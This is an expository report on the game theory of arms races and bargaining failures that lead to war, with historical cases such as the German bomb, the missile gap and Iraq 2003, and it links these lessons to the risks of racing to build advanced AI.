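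The drawback is that peaceful governments occasionally disarm in front of an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no system of cheap talk can prevent this, because a government committed to building weapons will never reveal itself. Talks can also fail because both sides ignore them, and they don't help if each side would build whatever the other did, or if the danger is a false alarm from a faulty warning system. Cheap talk can work here because most governments want the same thing and need only enough confidence to act on it, whereas in the case Fearon examined it failed because an aggressor and its victim wanted opposite things.

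Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each kind of negotiator. In 1913 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday". They classify him as a sincere dove, who would arm only if Germany refused, and Germany did refuse. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's and later broke the agreement, as an insincere dove would. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms agreements with it. These cases illustrate the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Baliga and Sjöström chose them to fit.

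### If the rival really is aggressive

During the Cold War, many American strategists argued that wars happen because too little is done to deter an aggressor, who takes restraint for weakness. They rejected the idea that mistrust was the main danger. On this deterrence view, an arms build-up may even prevent a war by ensuring that an aggressor would lose too much by starting one. Those who held the spiral view, that wars grow out of mutual fear, wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while deterrence theorists wanted it to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström say their model cannot settle the argument because it assumes that mistrust is the problem.

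Either policy can be a serious mistake if the government is wrong about its rival. Jervis suggests that France may have erred in the 1920s by keeping a large army and reacting quickly to any German assertiveness, which risked creating unnecessary hostility. Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s. Many in Britain were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they thought the First World War had been an avoidable accident. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security. Leaders who have learned about the security dilemma may therefore be more likely to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear.

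Suppose that a peaceful rival will copy whatever the state does, while an aggressive one will build regardless. Under the earlier payoffs, a state that builds against a peaceful rival gets −2 instead of 0, a loss of 2. A state that holds back against an aggressive rival gets −8 instead of −2, a loss of 6. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the rival is aggressive is below one in four.

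This threshold is higher than one in seven because the state now accounts for the fact that its own weapons will provoke a peaceful rival. It would be higher still if the payoffs included the danger that an arms race leads to war, or that haste causes accidents. A deterrence theorist would reply that a loss of 8 is far too small for a country that might be conquered. The two camps could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about policy, because they differ in their estimates of the rival's intentions and of how bad defeat would be.

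On the deterrence view, uncertainty about what a rival can afford, rather than about its intentions, can also cause an arms race. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* formally models this hawkish position, with two states that have a real conflict of interest and at least one that may be unable to sustain higher military spending. A state might then keep building arms to find out whether its rival can keep up. Such a race might end if the state knew how much its rival could afford, but knowing that the rival felt threatened would do little to stop it. The model also supports the familiar complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

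### Learning from restraint

Governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model choose only once, so they can't learn from each other's behaviour as real rivals do over decades. Kydd's earlier model lets states build arms over several periods and learn something from what their rivals build. It divides states into "greedy" ones that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. With only two kinds, fear can't spread through a chain of increasingly nervous governments, so security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

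The missile example in the previous section shows how this might work. One act of restraint lowered the chance that the rival was aggressive from 50% to about 14%, well below the 25% at which restraint in return becomes worthwhile. A second equally informative act would lower it to about 3%. If the rival had built the missiles instead of showing restraint, the chance would have risen from 50% to about 69%. This increase in fear is rational, and Kydd likewise argues that an arms build-up should alarm a rival even if nobody is biased or confused.

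This kind of learning should limit the spiral, since it lets two peaceful states recognize each other. But one of them has to hold back first, when building looks safer and there is still a 50% chance that the other is aggressive. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially expensive, are the most likely to show they are peaceful by holding back. Strong states that can easily afford a race have less reason to take the risk.

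Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful than Jervis, who thought a strong defence would make it easier for peaceful states to recognise each other. If defence is much easier than attack, even aggressive states will buy defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't show that a state is peaceful. A state then has to make very large concessions to show that it is. Montgomery argues for much narrower conditions than Jervis's, in which states can reveal their motives safely only if others can tell offensive from defensive weapons and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Montgomery's cases include Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies. A state may not be able to safely make a risky show of restraint in the conditions where its rival would learn most from it.

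Learning also takes time and requires governments to see what their rivals are building. So the spiral is probably most dangerous early in a rivalry, or when a new weapon is easy to hide and governments must commit before they can see what the other side has done.

### Do arms races end in war?

If the spiral view is right, disputes between states that have been racing should end in war more often than other disputes. The best-known attempt to test this is Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which covered 99 serious disputes involving great powers between the early nineteenth century and 1965. Wallace used military spending in the years before each dispute to decide whether the two sides had been in an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

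Critics soon questioned the gap between 82% and 4%, because Wallace had counted each pair of opponents separately, so the two world wars supplied a large share of his cases. Paul Diehl, in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), combined such overlapping cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up by both sides ended in war, while 10 of the 13 wars in his study began without such a build-up. Susan Sample later found that build-ups did make war more likely in disputes between major powers before the Second World War, but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, although much else changed after 1945.

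Scholars still disagree about how closely arms races and wars are correlated, and even a strong correlation would not show that the races caused the wars. A government that expects a war will arm for it, so the expectation of war may have caused the race. These studies also begin with disputes that had already become serious, so they would miss cases where an arms build-up discouraged a rival from starting a dispute, as deterrence theorists would predict.

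## How does doubt about strength and resolve lead to war?

Even bitter rivals have a reason to settle, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Fearon illustrates this with two people who must agree how to divide $100. They can instead fight for the whole sum, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

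The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and let *p* be A's chance of winning a war for it. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, so A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers a settlement if its share is larger than *p* − *a*, and B prefers one if A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between those two values to war, and such settlements always exist because war always costs something.

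These costs are relative to how much a state wants the territory, so a low cost means high resolve. A government that barely cares about the territory has a high cost of war even if few of its soldiers would die.

The argument assumes that leaders dislike gambling with their countries and can divide whatever is in dispute. Some prizes do seem indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be split between them. But Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon admits that nationalism has made such trades harder. He thinks the real puzzle is why governments fail to find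 or accept a settlement that would suit them both.

### A gamble worth taking

War can start because a government may not know how much it can safely demand. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 and its cost of war is 0.10. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, which B must either accept or fight. B will give up as much as 0.55 if its cost is low and 0.75 if it is high.

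| | B's cost is high (0.25) | B's cost is low (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 0.55** | B accepts, and A gets 0.55 | B accepts, and A gets 0.55 |
| **A demands 0.75** | B accepts, and A gets 0.75 | B fights, and A can expect 0.40 |

If *h* is the chance that B's cost is high, the larger demand gives A 0.75*h* + 0.40(1 − *h*) on average, or 0.40 + 0.35*h*. This is more than the safe 0.55 when *h* is above 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. If A thinks B's cost is 60% likely to be high, it can expect 0.61 from the larger demand, so it makes that demand. If that estimate is right, war follows in 40% of cases.

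A and B agree about their relative strength, and A has reasoned correctly. If war comes, A will wish it had asked for 0.55, but the gamble was still the better choice given what it knew. If B's costs of war were low, it would want to warn A, but it would give the same warning if its costs were high, to get better terms.

With full information, A would always demand the most that B would accept, and there would be no war. But partial information can make war more likely. If A first thinks that a high-cost B is only 30% likely, it makes the safe demand, which carries no risk of war. If its spies then find signs of weakness that raise the estimate to 60%, A makes a larger demand that only a high-cost B would accept. The risk of war rises from zero to 40%, even if the spies did their work well.

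A is more careful when war would cost it more. If fighting cost A 0.40 instead of 0.10, it would risk war only if it thought B was more than 69% likely to have high costs.

The model can predict how likely war is, but not whether a particular dispute will end in one. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

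### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued earlier that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would expect to gain $80 from fighting, so no division of the money could satisfy them both. Before the war of 1904, Russian and Japanese estimates of their own chances of winning added up to well over 100%.

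In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that two rational sides cannot knowingly go to war just because each expects to win. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Alice rolls a 4 and at first thinks she will probably win. But Bob would refuse to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4 and she can at best tie. She should therefore refuse, and so should Bob if he has a 4. Only players with a 5 or 6 would then still play, which makes a 5 a bad bet too. That leaves only players with a 6, who would also refuse because they would pay the fee just to tie.

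A government can reason in the same way. If its rival is also willing to fight, the rival probably knows something encouraging, so the government should become less confident. Fey and Ramsay find that this result holds even when leaders are somewhat irrational, such as when they ignore unpleasant news. It can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that don't come from private information.

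The result also depends on either side being able to choose a settlement right up to the start of the war. In the 43% example, A learns that B's cost is low when B rejects the demand for 0.75. A would then gladly go back to 0.55, but the model's rules don't allow it. Fey and Ramsay say that such a war results from those rules, not from optimism on both sides. If the two governments had a hotline, one would call with an offer that the other would accept.

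Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the standard model shows how mutual optimism leads to war. In their version, A is unsure of B's strength rather than B's costs. A makes a risky demand only if it is confident enough that B is weak, and B rejects that demand only if it is strong. War therefore happens if and only if both are optimistic. Suppose B has a 60% chance of winning if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.10. By their formula, A makes the risky demand if it thinks the chance that B is strong is at most 50%. That threshold is the difference in B's chances of winning divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' costs, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1).

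Slantchev and Tarar also object that Fey and Ramsay's models allow one side to impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. An invader that expects to gain more from war than from the proposed terms has no reason to stop just because its victim wants to negotiate. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) maintain that in models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war.

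Both camps accept that private information can lead to war, and much of their dispute is about when to measure optimism. A is optimistic when it makes its demand but not after B refuses. The hot line is a useful idea, but if A were known to lower its demand after every refusal, a high-cost B would refuse the first demand too. A would then no longer learn much about B's resolve from the refusal.

Real leaders may not reason like Alice and Bob. Fearon points out that if they did, records of past crises should show leaders lowering their estimates of their chances of winning because a rival stood firm. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He suggests that leaders may disagree about relative strength more because wars are hard to predict than because states keep secrets. If so, two general staffs could share all their files and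 still both expect to win.

### Wars that better information would not prevent

The commitment problem described at the start can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disputed region is worth 1 to whoever holds it this decade and 4 over all the decades after that. B has an even chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance after this decade, because A is growing stronger. Each side loses 0.5 by fighting, whether or not it wins, and the winner keeps the region permanently.

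If B fights now, it can expect half of 5, minus the cost of 0.5, which is 2. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole region for this decade, worth 1. After that, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting, which is 20% of 4, minus 0.5, or 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3 to B, so B attacks. Sharing the region equally forever would give each side 2.5, more than the 2 each expects from a war now. But B knows that A would have no reason to keep sharing equally once it was stronger.

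In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, not necessarily an attack by its rising rival. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

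Giving up territory can create the same problem. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both clearly wanted to avoid. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that the common element in such cases is a large, rapid shift in power, whether it comes from economic growth, a first strike or a concession.

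Powell also argues that missing information is a poor explanation for long wars. Each side learns from fighting how strong and determined the other is, so a war caused by ignorance should end once both have learned enough. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 that Powell cites lasted about 15 months on average, but 13 lasted three years or more. Such wars are uncommon but among the most destructive. Long civil wars are much more common, and 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon himself later found that after a few years of civil war, the two sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Fighting doesn't remove all doubt, because governments can keep bluffing during a war to get better terms, but it seems very unlikely that doubt alone could keep a war going for a decade.

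The approach of war in 1939 poses a different problem for the informational explanation, because war became more likely as Britain's uncertainty about Hitler fell. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official thought that Hitler might be planning to expand eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France kept making larger concessions, hoping to find out what would satisfy him. When Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly sure that he was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Under the standard model, knowing Hitler's aims should have led Britain to concede whatever he required, because some concession is always better than a costly war.

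Germany's uncertainty about whether Britain would fight might still explain part of what happened. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had some reason to think it would back down over Poland. Powell accepts that this explanation fits the events of 1939. But by the summer of 1940 Germany could hardly doubt that Britain would fight, and it launched an all-out air offensive anyway.

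Powell still thinks information is important, and he says the story of the 1930s makes no sense without it. But his evidence suggests that ignorance better explains why a war starts than how long it lasts. This matters for catastrophic risk, because a short war between great powers and one that lasts for years are very different disasters.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

Ignorance and broken promises can also combine to cause war. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. A weapons programme is also easier to hide than rapid growth. If a rival can see a state's decision to invest, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter the investment, and peace prevails. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and present it as a fait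 accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose A would lose 10 if B acquired a new weapon, and 4 by fighting a preventive war that removed the danger. B would gain 3 from the weapon but lose 20 in a war, plus another 1 if the war destroyed a programme it had already paid for.

If A can see what B is doing, it attacks whenever B builds, so B doesn't build and A has no reason to attack. If A can't see, peace is no longer stable, because B would build if A never attacked, and A would then want to attack. But if A always attacked, B would save its money and A would be fighting for nothing. The only equilibrium is a 40% chance that B is building and a 75% chance that A attacks, which means A finds no programme in 60% of its wars.

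Reducing A's losses from war doesn't solve the problem. If A loses only 2 from a preventive war, the balance comes at a 20% chance that B is building, and A finds no programme in 80% of its wars. A government with a more threatening army deters more programmes, but it is also willing to attack on weaker suspicions.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 looks like a war of this kind. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a team sent to search the country, found no stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear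 programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, but that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume weapons work once international sanctions ended.

Iraq had said before the war that it had no such weapons. This was essentially true, but Iraq would have said the same if it had been hiding weapons, and it had a record of lying. Until 1995 it had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, so it could not later prove to inspectors that they were gone. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had been more concerned about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Full openness might have reassured the United States but emboldened Iran.

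The case fits the theory in several respects. A much stronger state attacked a weaker one on ambiguous evidence, and the programme it feared did not exist. But a lack of information does not fully explain the decision to invade. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

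The Bush administration may have thought that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, as it had done before. Some of its confidence came from misperception. Most American agencies thought that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for rockets. The administration might also have invaded anyway. Removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998, and President Bush's final ultimatum required him to leave the country, a demand no weapons inspection could have satisfied. Better information would probably have made the war much harder to justify to Congress and the public. Whether it would have prevented the war depends on how much the weapons mattered to the decision.

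### When the lesson is a nuclear war

War can reveal how strong a state is when diplomacy cannot. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise, and a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is not as weak as it looks. A war between states with conventional weapons is terrible, but the survivors can use what they learned about each other's strength to make peace. Nuclear powers might destroy each other before either could act on what it had learned.

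The destructiveness of nuclear war also changes the bargaining. Suppose A and B each hold half of a disputed territory, and a war would do each of them damage equal to ten times the value of the whole territory. Both would rather give up all of it than fight. If A were certain that B would give way rather than fight, A could take B's half.

A's doubt about whether B would fight protects B. Compared with leaving things as they are, A gains 0.5 if B gives way and loses 10 if B fights, so a chance of about 5% that B would fight is enough to deter A. Here uncertainty about resolve helps to keep the peace, which is one reason a nuclear power might want to leave its red lines vague. But the protection depends on A estimating the chance correctly, and no government has enough experience of nuclear war to know whether its estimate is right. If A puts the chance at 3% when it is really 30%, it will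 take the territory and run a 30% risk of nuclear war.

Nuclear powers can test each other through limited fighting, as India and Pakistan did in the mountains near Kargil in 1999. Such fighting may reveal something about each side's resolve, but only because it could escalate.

Nuclear weapons should make preventive war less attractive too. In the example of the hidden programme, A would never attack if it would lose more from the war than the 10 it would lose by letting B have the weapon. The danger is therefore greatest before a rival can retaliate. The danger could return if a nuclear power expected a new technology to take away its second-strike capability, or thought it could stop the technology by something short of war, such as sabotaging an AI project.

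## What happened when great powers misjudged each other's weapons programmes?

Great powers rarely attack each other over weapons that do not exist, but they have sometimes spent huge sums trying to match programmes that their rivals had abandoned or never started. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) argues that the United States did this twice in twenty years. Fear of a German atomic bomb led to the Manhattan Project, and fear of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles led to a rapid missile build-up. In both cases, he says, the rival was not racing. Belfield uses these cases to warn people who might one day call for a sprint to build advanced AI.

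### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled the Nazis knew how able their former colleagues were and saw no reason why Germany would lose its lead. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. The scientists had little other evidence of a German programme and inferred one mainly from Germany's scientific ability. Roosevelt approved an American atomic programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, it cost 0.4% of American GDP.

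Germany considered a similar effort but decided against it in 1942. According to Belfield, the armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, also could not rule out that a chain reaction would set fire to the atmosphere.

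In late 1944, an American team following the Allied armies into Strasbourg found German physicists' papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. That autumn a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, that there was no German bomb to deter. Rotblat resigned, the only scientist on the project to do so, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling the others why. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Los Alamos tested its first bomb in July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

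The project had other purposes by then. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent about $2 billion on the bomb. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its main purpose was to subdue the Russians. Another physicist, Robert Wilson, said decades later that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the project's start much better than its continuation.

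Belfield thinks the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because governments would have struggled to justify the spending in peacetime. He wonders whether states might have agreed to control the bomb if it had first appeared after Stalin's death in 1953. A delay of some years is plausible, but a full decade is a guess. Physicists in several countries already understood that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union would have had its own reasons to want one.

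### The Soviet bomb comes early

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Groves said it could take up to twenty years to get a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked uranium. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test a few days later, but so few people were told that CIA analysts circulated their old forecast again on 20 September.

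American officials had misjudged both how much uranium the Soviet Union could find and how many atomic secrets it had stolen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. American secrecy had also helped the Soviet Union. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

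The shock of the Soviet test helped speed up the arms race. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, although leading scientists including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had strongly opposed it. A better forecast might not have prevented this, since the United States would still have faced a Soviet bomb and might have started work on the hydrogen bomb even sooner. But after 1949 American analysts had good reason to worry about underestimating Soviet science again.

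### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In December the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the programme had extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. They thought the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 500 two or three years after that.

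Their flight-test evidence consisted of four launches, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The intelligence deputy of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed forces, doubted that the Soviet Union had begun testing a specific ICBM.

The figure of 500 was meant to measure what Soviet industry could manage, not to forecast what the Soviet Union would build. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an August 1958 report later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies said they had chosen the numbers 100 and 500 arbitrarily and had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missile. A busy official could easily have mistaken the figure for a forecast.

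As the Soviet Union tested fewer missiles than expected, the agencies pushed back their forecasts of when it would deploy them. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) lists the changes. In May 1958 the agencies moved their forecast for the first ten missiles back by about six months, to 1959. In November they decided that the build-up to 500 would probably take three years, although two was possible. A panel of outside experts that met in August 1959 had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test launches by that July, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace.

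Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the agency. In 1957, US intelligence agencies had noted that past Soviet announcements of this kind generally rested on real achievements. That was a sensible reason to believe the first announcement, but relying on it made them easier to deceive when Khrushchev began to lie.

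In February 1960 the agencies issued *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, their first forecast of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers. They revised it three times over the next nineteen months, as the table shows. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the September 1961 figures from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and most of the rest from Parkinson and Potter. The Office of the Historian published both the February 1960 and September 1961 estimates.

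| Date of forecast | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Army and Navy for mid-1961 | Air Force for mid-1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
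| **Actual number** | **4** | | | **91** | |

The main forecast for August 1960 is the CIA director's, because the agencies could not agree on one. The September 1961 range describes Soviet strength at the time of writing. The actual numbers come from CIA analysis later in the 1960s. Belfield, following the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, writes that the June 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at only four. But in the declassified text, the agencies still put it at 50 to 100, and even in September their lowest figure was more than twice the actual number.

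### Numbers deduced from motives

The agencies could be so wrong about missiles because they had very little direct evidence. They had good figures on bomber production, but, as the CIA (1961) explained in an annex to the June estimate, they relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles, including what they knew of Soviet military thinking. In the February 1960 forecast, they worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases, then judged whether Soviet leaders would want that many. Most agencies thought Soviet leaders wanted a strong deterrent that could also strike first in a crisis. The Air Force thought they wanted decisive superiority, so it predicted a larger force.

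This reasoning was partly circular. Analysts estimated the size of the force from their beliefs about Soviet intentions, and readers then took the estimates as evidence of those intentions. Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, recalled that the lower count virtually demolished the premise that the Soviet Union, like Hitler, was bent on world conquest. He reasoned that if it had wanted to disarm the United States, it would have hurried to build missiles while it had the chance.

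He may have read too much into the small number. By September 1961 the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, because the missile was too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller one. The first missile's fuel had to stay extremely cold and could not remain in it for long. The agencies still thought the leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. Khrushchev was lying about his ICBMs, but he could already do terrible damage to America's allies with about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. The agencies had estimated that force correctly.

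### How the agencies found out

In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been deploying ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and classed four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of activity on that scale.

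The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing Soviet missiles. This was possible, because U-2 spy planes had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected missile sites, and the flights stopped. As late as June 1961 the agencies could not decide whether they had found so little because Soviet security was good or because there was little to find.

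The first successful photographic satellite flew in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. Partial coverage can rule out a large force but not a small one. Suppose satellites have covered half the country and bases are scattered at random. A single base has an even chance of escaping notice, but the chance that ten all escape is about one in a thousand.

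Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, also helped analysts. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically non-existent. At about the same time, test launches revealed that the Soviet Union was developing two newer missiles, so continued tests of the old one were no longer evidence that it would be widely deployed. By September all the agencies except the Air Force had enough evidence to agree that the gap did not exist.

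### The build-up that went ahead

By then the United States had about 40 ICBMs ready to fire. Yet in the same month, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying more long-range missiles, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 of a new type called Minuteman.

Officials changed their justification for the planned force. In 1961 they defended it as a means of destroying Soviet weapons in a controlled way, according to a budget paper published by the Office of the Historian. By late 1963 McNamara's main test was "assured destruction", meaning that after absorbing an attack the United States could still destroy 150 Soviet cities and kill 30% of the population. That December the budget director, Kermit Gordon, pointed out in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* that McNamara's own analysis made the need for Minuteman missiles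 beyond the 950 already approved "questionable".

The United States had made its first ICBM a top priority by 1955, before Sputnik, so fear of the missile gap probably did more to increase the size of the force than to start the programme. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the gap, and cutting the missile programme soon after taking office would have been awkward. Belfield thinks the fear brought both the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years, which seems too simple. In October 1961, an American speech revealed that Washington knew Khrushchev was bluffing. Belfield suspects that this humiliated him and contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

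### Who wanted high estimates?

The armed services had money at stake in these forecasts. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, consistently predicted the largest Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, predicted the smallest. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and concluded that the footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force also kept a list of suspected launch sites that it did not at first share with the other agencies.

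A table published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, lists the services' requests for the 1963 budget. The Air Force asked for 600 of its own Minuteman missiles and none of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missiles. The Navy asked for 160 Polaris and 100 Minuteman.

Politicians added to the pressure. In January 1960 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, defended the latest forecast at a Senate hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to know why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat. The senators were sceptical, and they would probably have questioned Dulles less harshly for predicting too many missiles.

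Even so, service interests cannot explain the whole error. In August 1960 the Army and Navy had an interest in playing down the Soviet force, but they still predicted 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, more than twelve times the real number. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, predicted 150. Lack of information probably explains why all the estimates were too high, while service interests help to explain why the Air Force predicted 200 and the Navy 50. Better information also reduced the bias. As the evidence improved, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 fell from 200 to at least 120, and then to about 50. It stayed higher than the others, but satellite photographs limited how many missiles the Air Force could claim.

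The agencies had made a similar error over bombers. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers by 1960. A year later they cut this to 100 to 200, according to the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. But in the 1960s the Soviet Union built up its ICBMs faster than American analysts expected, and the analysts underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. If the military services' desire for more weapons always determined the estimates, the 1960s estimates should have been too high as well.

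### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed the country's stocks. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history.

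Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from defectors. One of them, Ken Alibek, had been deputy head of the nominally civilian agency that ran a large part of it, and he described the programme in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and one factory in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but Soviet scientists also worked on smallpox and plague, which do, so an accident with either could have been far worse.

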